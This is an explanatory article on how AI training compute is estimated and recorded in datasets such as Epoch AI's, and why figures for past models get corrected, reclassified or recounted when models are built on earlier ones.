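# Revisions and reclassification in historical AI training compute datasets

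## What do training compute datasets record, and where did they come from?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers rarely publish this figure, so since 2018 several groups of researchers have estimated it for past models and recorded the results in tables. Each row gives a model's name, release date and number of operations. The largest of these tables belongs to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Forecasters extend the trend in these estimates to guess how large future training runs will be. Regulators also use training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

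The rows for old models keep changing, sometimes years after release, and any growth rate that depends on them can change too.

### What one row describes

A modern AI model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using examples. A training run is one complete training process, and it has stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which developers feed the model a massive and varied body of data to produce a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Post-training then refines the base model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, often for one task or subject, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises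 it for bad ones. The developer who fine-tunes a base model may not be the one who built it.

For years, pretraining used nearly all of a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that it made up 90–99% of the total when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Leaving out post-training therefore made an estimate only a few percent too low, a much smaller error than its others. This omission has become harder to justify as developers have put more compute into training models to reason.

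Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and some papers report the number of these combined steps. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation of its database, counts each combined step as two FLOP, so copying such a paper's figure without doubling it gives half the right number. For some old models, the database gives integer operations instead, because those were the relevant ones. It makes no adjustment for precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a more demanding 32-bit one.

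The compute figure normally covers only the final training run. Developers usually train a system several times with different settings before settling on a version, but papers often leave those attempts out, so Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines compute usage by the final version of the system. Training compute datasets therefore don't show the total compute a laboratory used for research.

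### Two ways to estimate the figure

Some papers state their training compute. For the rest, researchers can estimate it from the number of operations the model's design requires or from the hardware used to train it.

The count is simplest for a dense transformer, the standard design for language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). In the forward pass, where the model computes its output, each parameter costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, counting a token again each time the model goes back over it, the total is

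C ≈ 6 × N × D

Epoch AI's *Records* page, which defines the database's fields, uses Meta's Llama 2 70B as its example. The model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens give a training compute of 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters active for each token. The formula also omits part of the attention mechanism, whose compute grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. They warn that training mainly on very long texts would need a finer formula. Reinforcement learning requires a larger adjustment because the model has to generate its own training text. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 6 × N × D for ordinary training,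 but for reinforcement learning it adds one forward pass to generate the text and another to run a reference model over it. Each pass adds 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, bringing the total to roughly 10 FLOP.

The hardware method multiplies four things:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 days of computing time on Nvidia V100 chips, but not which number format it used. Epoch assumes 16-bit arithmetic, at which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400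 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch gives 30–50% as the typical utilization range for large runs, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

The hardware and counting methods tend to agree where both can be used. For Llama 2 70B, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 8% below the count. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP from hardware and 4.7 × 10^17 from counting for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. The gap was wider for a 2016 system that searched for neural network designs, at 31 units against 22. Erben and colleagues say the two methods usually differ by no more than a factor of two.

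Epoch AI prefers counting operations when there is enough information, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilization, and estimators have assumed different values. In 2018, OpenAI typically assumed 33% for graphics chips. In a January 2022 guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for everything else, though they were uncertain about the best value. Hardware estimates from different periods can therefore differ by about a quarter solely because of the assumed utilization. For regulation, however, Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method because it covers unusual training procedures without a special formula and does not require developers to reveal a model's design.

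When a developer discloses neither a model's design nor its training hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are much rougher, so each row in the dataset has a confidence label.

### From 15 systems to 3,731 models

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's analysis on May 16, 2018. Its chart had 15 points, running from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a game-playing program from late 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate it. They checked most of the figures with the systems' developers and aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

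The rule for choosing systems shaped the dataset as much as the compute calculations did. OpenAI's chart tracked systems that used a lot of compute. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, needed only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, so OpenAI left it out of the trend and listed it in an appendix of results with modest compute. A chart of important systems would have included it, since it's hard to think of a more important one from that year.

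In November 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues published an addendum that added ten older papers to the chart. The earliest system was the perceptron, a simple learning machine dated 1959 on the chart. Old papers often omit details of the computer used, so the OpenAI team sometimes rebuilt the models in code to count their operations, and aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

The next additions were new releases, which extended the record without changing its earlier years. Alex Lyzhov's *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) added estimates for recent large models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that growth in compute for the largest models had nearly stopped. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counted seven new models behind that conclusion, which shows how little data the early arguments rested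 on.

To get a broader base, Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, drawing on literature reviews, historical accounts, lists of highly cited papers, suggestions from individuals and parts of three other collections. To qualify, a system had to involve learning, have reported experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for instance through more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect citations, so the team used its own judgement for those. The team acknowledged that the dataset has important biases and probably contains mistakes. They recorded their reasoning for each estimate in the spreadsheet cells, so later readers can check the figures.

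That spreadsheet grew into Epoch AI's database. The institute opened its data hub in June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, and the collection of notable models then had over 800 entries. In July 2025 the institute expanded the documentation from notable models to every model it had recorded, including those that staff had come across while researching other subjects, such as algorithmic progress and AI for biology. On November 27, 2026, the *Records* page gave a total of 3,731 models.

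Only 1,429 of those models, or 38%, have a training compute figure, while 64% have a parameter count. A growth rate for compute can use only the models with a compute figure, and usually uses far fewer, so the size of the database is a poor guide to how much evidence supports a trend. The total also depends on when it was counted, and other Epoch AI pages from 2026 still listed "over 3500" models or "over two thousand". Economists call a dataset as it stood on a given date a vintage, and a result from this database means little unless its vintage is given.

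An automated search looks for new releases every week, and staff add other models by hand. Epoch AI expects major models to be in the dataset within two weeks of release. The rest are added during periodic literature reviews, which may be long after release.

### How a growth rate comes out of the table

The figures run from roughly 10^4 FLOP in the 1950s to above 10^26 now, too wide a range for an ordinary graph. Analysts take the logarithm of each figure and fit a straight line against release date:

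log10(C) = a + b × t

Here t is the date in years, and a and b are the values that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. A straight line on this scale means that compute grows by the same factor every year. The slope b is in orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) per year. The yearly growth factor is 10^b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log10(2) / b, or about 3.6 / b.

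Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated November 5, 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models, here the top five by compute, has grown 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It also gives this rate as 0.7 orders of magnitude per year and as a doubling every 5.2 months.

| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 0.15 | 24 months |
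| 2.3x | 0.36 | 10 months |
| 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

Rounding can hide a real difference or suggest a false one. Growth of 0.6 OOM per year is about 4x, while 0.7 is about 5x, and after five years the faster trend is about three times higher.

Changing a model's compute figure by d orders of magnitude (OOM) changes the slope of the fitted trend line by d × (t − m) / S, where t is the model's release date, m is the average release date in the sample, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all the dates from m. Suppose a sample has eleven models, one every half year, and a slope of 0.70 OOM per year, or 5.0x per year. Doubling the figure for the newest model raises the slope to about 0.73, or 5.3x per year. A tenfold increase raises it to 0.79, or 6.2x, but the same increase for the middle model doesn't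 change the slope. Errors at the ends of the period therefore change the slope most, and developers now disclose least about recent models.

Published intervals cover part of this. Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples from their own rows, multiplying each figure by a random factor between ½ and 2, and refitting the line each time. This accounts for chance in the selection and independent errors in the estimates, but not for models that nobody had entered yet or a mistake that pushes many figures in the same direction.

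Revisions come in four kinds. A correction changes the compute figure of a model already in the dataset. A reclassification moves a model into or out of a category, such as "notable" or "frontier", because the model's data, the category's rule or the other models changed. A link records that developers built a model from an earlier one, and settles whether the earlier model's compute counts towards the later model's total. A late addition puts a model into the dataset long after its release.

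## Why does the figure for a finished training run change?

The number of operations a training run used is fixed once the run ends, but researchers may still correct their estimate of it, for five main reasons. The developer may disclose something new, such as the number of chips. Researchers may switch between the hardware method and counting operations. They may change an assumption about utilization, number format, active parameters or how many times the model went through its data. They may find a mistake in the arithmetic or the units. Indirect evidence may also appear, such as a remark about cost or a set of test scores.

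Some of these corrections are tiny, and others change the figure severalfold. Estimators can disagree even about a well-described run, such as that of the first Transformer, whose developers published nearly everything an estimator needs.

### Several figures for one Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues described two translation models in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The larger one had 213 million parameters. They trained it for 300,000 steps, which took 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. At each step the model processed about 25,000 tokens of source text and 25,000 tokens of its translation.

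Their own estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time and the speed:

8 × 3.5 × 86,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

"Attention Is All You Need" estimates the "sustained" speed of Nvidia's P100 chip at 9.5 trillion operations per second. But Nvidia's advertised maximum was 9.3 or 10.6 trillion, depending on the version, so the calculation makes almost no allowance for idle time. The result is closer to the most eight chips could have done in 3.5 days than to what the training required.

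Epoch AI uses the same model to show how to count operations layer by layer. The Transformer has six encoder layers, which read the source text, and six decoder layers, which write the translation. An encoder layer and a decoder layer together contain three attention sublayers and two fully connected ones. Epoch AI gets 2.6 million FLOP per token for each attention sublayer and 17 million for each fully connected one:

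6 × (3 × 2.6 million + 2 × 17 million) ≈ 250 million

The final layer, which scores every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, adds 61 million FLOP per token, so a forward pass takes about 310 million FLOP per token. Tripling that to include the backward pass, and multiplying by 7.5 billion tokens (25,000 × 300,000), gives 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP.

The shortcut formula, 6 × N × D, gives 9.6 × 10^18 for the same parameters and tokens, 38% more than the layer count. Embeddings seem to explain the difference. An embedding table converts each token into a list of numbers by looking it up, so its entries count as parameters but require no arithmetic. Epoch AI's parameter count for this model includes two such tables, which total 62 million parameters. Leaving them out reduces the shortcut's result to 6.8 × 10^18, within 3% of the layer count.

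That agreement is a coincidence. Vaswani and colleagues used a single table for both languages and reused it as the final layer, which scores the vocabulary. That layer uses every entry in a multiplication for every token, so the table's parameters belong in N.

The gap comes from the attention sublayers. Each sublayer has 16 heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. Epoch AI's example gives each head an input of 64 numbers. In "Attention Is All You Need", each head takes in the whole 1,024-number representation of a token and reduces it to 64. Putting 1,024 into Epoch AI's formula raises the compute for an attention sublayer from 2.6 million to 8.5 million FLOP per token, and the total to 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP. Using the actual vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens brings the total to 9.7 × 10^18, within 1% of the shortcut's result.

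Epoch AI had a check that might have caught this. Its parameter count, based on the same dimensions, is 210 million, and the published figure is 213 million. The totals are close only because two errors nearly cancel. The wrong input size leaves out about 53 million attention parameters, and counting three separate vocabulary tables instead of the model's one adds about 54 million. Epoch AI's original guide to these methods gives the same layer count as the current documentation, so the mistake has lasted for years in the estimate for one of the most closely studied models in the field.

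The hardware method can't be used to determine which figure is right either, because both imply ordinary chip speeds. The chips ran at 42% of the speed that Vaswani and colleagues assumed if the training took 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and at 30% if it took 7.0 × 10^18. OpenAI's 2018 figure of 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, is about what the hardware method gives at OpenAI's usual rate of 33%.

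| Calculation | FLOP | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × N × D without embeddings | 6.8 × 10^18 | 62 million parameters do no arithmetic |
| Epoch AI's layer count | 7.0 × 10^18 | Each attention head takes in 64 numbers |
| Hardware, with utilization | 6.9–9.2 × 10^18 | Chips ran at 30–40% of 9.5 trillion FLOP/s |
| 6 × N × D | 9.6 × 10^18 | All 213 million parameters process 7.5 billion tokens |
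| Layer count with the published dimensions | 9.7 × 10^18 | Each head takes in 1,024 numbers |
| 6 × N × D, adding source and translation | 1.9 × 10^19 | All parameters process 15 billion tokens |
| Vaswani and colleagues' hardware estimate | 2.3 × 10^19 | Chips ran at close to full speed |

Even a careful reader could easily double the answer by using 15 billion tokens in the calculation. Each batch contained 50,000 tokens, but the encoder processes the source tokens and the decoder processes the translated ones, so each parameter handles roughly half of them. The best-supported value is about 9.6 × 10^18. Replacing the developers' own figure with this value would reduce the entry by 58%, or 0.38 orders of magnitude, without any new information about the run.

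### Corrections from changed assumptions

For Llama 2 70B, the gap between the hardware estimate (7.7 × 10^23 FLOP) and the count (8.4 × 10^23) is much smaller. Epoch AI based the hardware estimate on the 1,720,320 chip-hours that Meta reported for Nvidia A100s, a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 40%. The two figures would match at a utilization of 43.5%, which is well within the normal range, so the 40% assumption could account for the whole gap. The database records a utilization of 41.9%, which corresponds to 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about midway between the two figures.

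Meta also reported 3.3 million chip-hours for the whole Llama 2 family. Anyone who used that total for the 70B model alone would get 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the right figure.

Number format can matter much more than utilization, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers trained their medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four. When a paper doesn't state the format, Epoch AI usually guesses 32-bit arithmetic for models trained before 2019 and 16-bit for large company models after that.

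Some papers don't name the chip they used. For these, Epoch AI's original guide recommends using the average speed of chips in that year's papers, and it provides a table of averages from 35 publications. For 32-bit arithmetic, the average rises from 9.4 trillion operations per second in 2018 to 67.9 trillion in 2019. If two identical runs on unnamed chips were published in December 2018 and January 2019, the estimate for the second would be about seven times higher. If Vaswani and colleagues had not named their chip, using the 2017 average would have lowered the hardware estimate by 39%.

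The counting method depends on knowing how much data the model saw, including repeats. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B on 9 trillion tokens, and 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But *Compute-intensive models*, a table that Epoch AI published in early 2025, lists the dataset size as 6.75 trillion because Epoch AI converted tokens to words at 0.75 words per token. Recalculating compute from that column as if it were in tokens gives a figure 25% too low. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's notes in the table start from second-hand reports of 13 trillion tokens seen during training, and Epoch AI assumes that this included two passes through the text. Counting the text only once would halve the compute estimate.

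Learning whether a model is dense or a mixture of experts can change the figure even more, since only the active parameters count. Epoch AI's figure for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, assumes 500 billion parameters that are all active. The parameter count comes from an online post, and the token count comes from an estimate that ByteDance used about a tenth of 500 terabytes of data. If only 50 billion parameters turned out to be active, the figure would fall tenfold.

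Unit errors are easy to make. Epoch AI's original guide rounds a petaflop/s-day to 10^20 operations, which is 16% too high. This rounding may have affected the figure for the 2016 system that searched for neural network designs. OpenAI's count of 22 petaflop/s-days is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, but Epoch AI's table of training cluster sizes lists 2.2 × 10^21, exactly what the rounded conversion gives, though the match could be chance. Epoch AI also found that profilers, which are programs that count a model's operations automatically, can be very inaccurate. Some ignore operations that their developers never implemented, and some count a multiplication and an addition as one FLOP.

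### What a confidence label covers

The three main confidence labels originally described how much an estimator had to assume. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defined "Confident" to mean that the developers or another source had reported every input, so the estimate needed no major assumptions. "Likely" meant that some inputs were assumptions but most key information was available. "Speculative" meant that the estimate relied on several assumptions that could be wrong.

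In June 2024 Epoch AI gave the labels numerical meanings, as 90% intervals:

| Label | Range either way | In orders of magnitude | Range for a figure of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 0.5 | 3.3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | 10x | 1 | 10^23 to 10^25 |
| Speculative | about 31x | 1.5 | 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^25 |

Even the best label, "Confident", allows a larger error than the factor of two that Sevilla and colleagues used when they simulated mistakes in their 2022 dataset. Nearly all the Transformer figures above would fit inside a "Confident" interval around 9.6 × 10^18. A correction of 20% or 50% to a "Confident" row is therefore unremarkable and doesn't mean the label was wrong.

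Each row has one label for training compute, parameters and dataset size, and it describes whichever is the most uncertain. Epoch AI notes that this is usually compute, but not always, so an analyst can't simply use the label as an error bar for compute. If a developer states a model's compute exactly but outsiders have to guess the size of its dataset, the row will have a low rating because of the dataset.

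GPT-4's confidence label implies a much wider range than the interval in its notes. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the notes in *Compute-intensive models* give a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. That's a factor of 2.6 below the estimate and 2.1 above it, narrow enough for "Confident". Epoch AI labels the estimate "Speculative" because it had to work from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Taken literally, that label would allow anything from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. Where the notes contain an interval, it is a better guide than the label.

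In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP sorted estimates into "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative". Epoch AI labeled GPT-4 low-precision and Doubao-pro high-precision there, with the same compute figures as in the earlier table, where both were "Speculative". For Doubao-pro, the earlier label is much easier to defend, given where the inputs to its compute estimate came from.

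### Working backwards from test scores

Epoch AI has estimated compute from benchmark scores for several leading models released since 2023 whose developers disclosed too little information. Benchmarks are standard tests of areas such as knowledge, mathematics and coding. The method, which Epoch AI calls imputation, works because, among models of similar efficiency, those trained with more compute tend to score higher.

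Epoch AI begins with models whose compute is known, and collects their scores on several benchmarks. For each benchmark it then fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that relates score to compute. In its simplest form the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

where s is the score as a fraction, x is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, m is the value of x at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Reversing the formula turns a score into a compute estimate:

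x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

Epoch AI does this for every benchmark on which the undisclosed model has a score and takes the median of the answers. It may then adjust that median using what it knows about the developer's hardware.

The method is least reliable near the top of a benchmark, where the curve is almost flat. If k is 2, raising a model's score from 50% to 55% would multiply the estimate by 1.3, while raising it from 90% to 95% would multiply it by 2.4. A small change in how someone ran the test could then look like a large difference in training compute.

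Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute was known and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen2 was 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, against a true value of 3.0 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-V2 it was 4.6 × 10^24 against 1.0 × 10^24, and for Llama 3.1 405B it was 2.6 × 10^25 against 3.8 × 10^25. All the tested models have downloadable weights, but Epoch AI mostly needs the method for closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If those companies get more performance out of each operation, the errors for their models could be larger and would tend to be in the same direction.

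Progress in algorithms can bias estimates of training compute that are based on a model's scores. A newer model may score higher because its developers found a better training method, and a curve relating scores to compute would then overestimate the compute used. Epoch AI reduces this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to impute a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model came out later than those with imputed figures and the estimate would probably be too high. It does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute while answering, which changes the relationship between their scores and their training compute.

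Epoch AI says to exclude imputed figures from any analysis of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the argument would be circular. Epoch AI used a fitted curve to convert each model's score into a compute figure, so plotting that figure against the same score puts the point near the curve and makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Users can filter out these rows with the database field that records the estimation method. Imputed figures don't make a study of compute growth over time circular, but they do bias it, because some of what looks like growth in compute may be progress in algorithms.

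### Corrections on record

A correction is certain only when dated records give two values for the same run. Few large recent models have such records. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the clearest case.

In early 2025, *Compute-intensive models* gave Grok 3's training compute as 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI had based this estimate on the length of training on a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and on xAI's statement that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has the same figure, rounded to 4.6 × 10^26. But a version of its table of training cluster sizes that includes Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives 80,000 chips and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3. The compute estimate had fallen by 25%. The lower chip count alone would have reduced it to 3.7 × 10^26, so another input must have fallen slightly too.

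The correction was small compared with the threefold range of Grok 3's "Confident" label. But it matters for other rows, because Epoch AI estimates some models' compute by comparing them with other models. If Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and xAI is right that this was 15 times as much as Grok 2, then Grok 2 used 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, not the 3.0 × 10^25 in the mid-2025 list. That would be barely more than GPT-4 used, and xAI had said that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4.

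Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 also starts from Grok 3. Epoch AI took what it knew about Grok 3's training, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. It warned that xAI's public statements are often vague. The recorded compute for Grok 4 has been stable. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question opened in September 2025, quotes Epoch AI's figure as 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the table of cluster sizes matches it. However, at the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, 246 million hours would produce 5 × 10^26 FLOP only at 57% utilization, above the usual 30–50%. Faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training could explain this, and so could a mistaken assumption.

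Epoch AI's mid-2025 figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is even less certain. It rests on the inference that Anthropic must have trained the model on a larger scale than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose own figure was imputed from benchmark scores. The figure for Inflection-2.5 depends on the one for GPT-4, because the developer of Inflection-2.5 said only that the model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. That would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI entered 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed the model used at least as much as its weaker predecessor, Inflection-2.

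Most other figures for large models hardly changed during this period. Sixteen models appear in both the early 2025 entries of *Compute-intensive models* and the mid-2025 list, and their figures agree to within 3%, a difference due to rounding. They include GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4's figure seems to date back to at least April 2024, when *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and described this as roughly a fifth of GPT-4's compute, which is consistent with 2.1 × 10^25. Gemini 1.0 Ultra may have had a higher figure in early 2024, around 9 × 10^25 instead of 5 × 10^25, but the evidence is second-hand.

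This stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because an estimate can stay the same for years if the developer discloses nothing that would contradict it. New evidence may also be too vague to change the figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI added the remark to its notes beside the benchmark estimate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used a similar comment about cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, almost a factor of ten.

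For these models, new estimates more often fill a blank than replace an earlier number, and filling a blank can affect a trend just as much. When Rahman and colleagues published their dataset, they had no compute estimates for Claude 3 or Gemini 1.5 Pro, though they thought both were probably among the largest models trained by then. Epoch AI later imputed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for each of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A growth rate fitted in April 2024 could not have used either model, but one fitted a year later could include both at their original release dates.

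The figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a strong candidate for a large correction. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, imputed from benchmarks. To estimate the run's cost, Epoch AI instead used hardware evidence, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the training time at 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilization and the chip's 16-bit peak, the low ends of both ranges give 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ends give 4.2 × 10^26. The lower result is 44% above the benchmark figure, and the higher one is more than six times as large. The choice of figure also affects comparisons with other models, including GPT-5, whose final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

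## What counts as one training run when models are built on earlier ones?

A dataset would need a rule for models built from earlier ones even if it had an exact compute figure for every training run. A company may fine-tune an existing base model, train it at length with reinforcement learning, or use it to generate training text for a smaller model. The dataset's maintainers then have to decide how much of the earlier compute to count toward the new model, and their choice can change the figure a hundredfold.

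### A base model and three fine-tunes

Suppose a company trains a base model with 10^25 FLOP and then makes three fine-tuned versions, using another 10^23 FLOP for each. Under new-compute counting, each version's training compute is only the 10^23 FLOP used to fine-tune it. Inherited counting adds the base model's compute, which brings the total for each version to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Base model | Each fine-tune | Models at or above 10^25 | Sum of the four rows |
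|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compute only | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| New plus inherited | 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^25 | 4 | 4.03 × 10^25 |

The chips performed 1.03 × 10^25 operations in all. Adding up the inherited totals counts the base model four times and gives nearly four times that amount, even though each total is correct for its own model. To avoid the mistake, an analyst can list the distinct runs behind each model. If A(m) is the set of runs that went into model m, including the last one, and c(r) is the compute of run r, then

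inherited total of m = sum of c(r) over every run r in A(m)

For a group of models, the analyst merges the sets before adding, so that a shared run appears once.

Revisions also spread differently under the two rules. If researchers correct the base model's figure from 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, inherited counting puts all four models below 10^25, while new-compute counting changes only one row. Under inherited counting, a figure can also change when researchers discover that one model was built on another. If a dataset lists a model at 10^23 FLOP and researchers then learn that its developer started from the 10^25 FLOP base model, the figure rises to 1.01 × 10^25, even though the compute estimate for each run is unchanged.

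### Base models in Epoch AI's database

In November 2023, Epoch AI added a column for fine-tuning compute and a way to link a model to its base model. Three years later, 709 of the 3,731 models in the database were linked to a base model, and only 260 had a fine-tuning figure. At least 449 of the linked models, or 63%, had no figure for fine-tuning alone.

Subtracting the base model's compute from the total rarely gives a reliable figure for fine-tuning compute, because both numbers are estimates. For Llama 3.1 405B, two ways of counting the same run's compute differed by about 6%. A 6% error in the estimate for a 10^25 FLOP base model is six times the compute of a 10^23 FLOP fine-tune.

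Epoch AI's *Records* page defines training compute as the total for a model, meaning pretraining plus fine-tuning. Its *Estimation* page defines it as the total including pretraining and any pretrained base models used as components, but adds that fine-tuning compute goes in its own column. That could be read to mean that the total excludes fine-tuning. The two definitions agree if the fine-tuning column repeats part of the total. Epoch AI probably intends this, since its older guide had both columns and already defined the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. On that reading, the database uses inherited counting, and the fine-tuning column holds the new compute.

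When a developer fine-tunes a previously published model, Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in the new row but leaves out its training time. If the base model took 100 days to train and the fine-tune took one day on the same chips, dividing the row's compute by its training time would make the chips look 101 times faster than they were.

Epoch AI uses yet another rule when it counts models. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts distinct training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. This avoids tracking a potentially huge number of variants but may miss some that matter in their own right.

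Epoch AI likewise says that its list of models above 10^25 FLOP does not separately count releases built on a model of that size, such as fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B. But the 33 models on the mid-2025 list include GPT-4o and two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, it presumed that OpenAI had built its "o-series" from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If OpenAI built both o1 and o3 from GPT-4o, the list includes one pretraining run three times, and Epoch AI's rule would remove o1 and o3.

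### Reasoning models and GPT-5

For most language models, post-training used to add only about 1% to the base model's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for reasoning models that made much more post-training worthwhile.

For its spending estimate, Epoch AI assumed that each o-series model took between 1% and 30% as much compute as its base model. GPT-4o's estimated compute is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a reasoning model made from it would have needed between 3.8 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of new compute. That range spans a factor of 30 and includes the EU's threshold. Adding the base model's compute would give a total between 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP, all of it above the threshold. Counting inherited compute therefore gives a much narrower range when the compute used for reinforcement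 learning is undisclosed.

Including the base model's compute in the total also hides growth. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the base model's compute, it would equal the base after eight months. New compute would have grown a hundredfold, but the total including the base model would only have roughly doubled. Epoch AI thought growth this fast could not last much more than a year.

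Much can depend on the rule for what counts as one training run, as with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's article ranks the two models without giving a FLOP figure for either.

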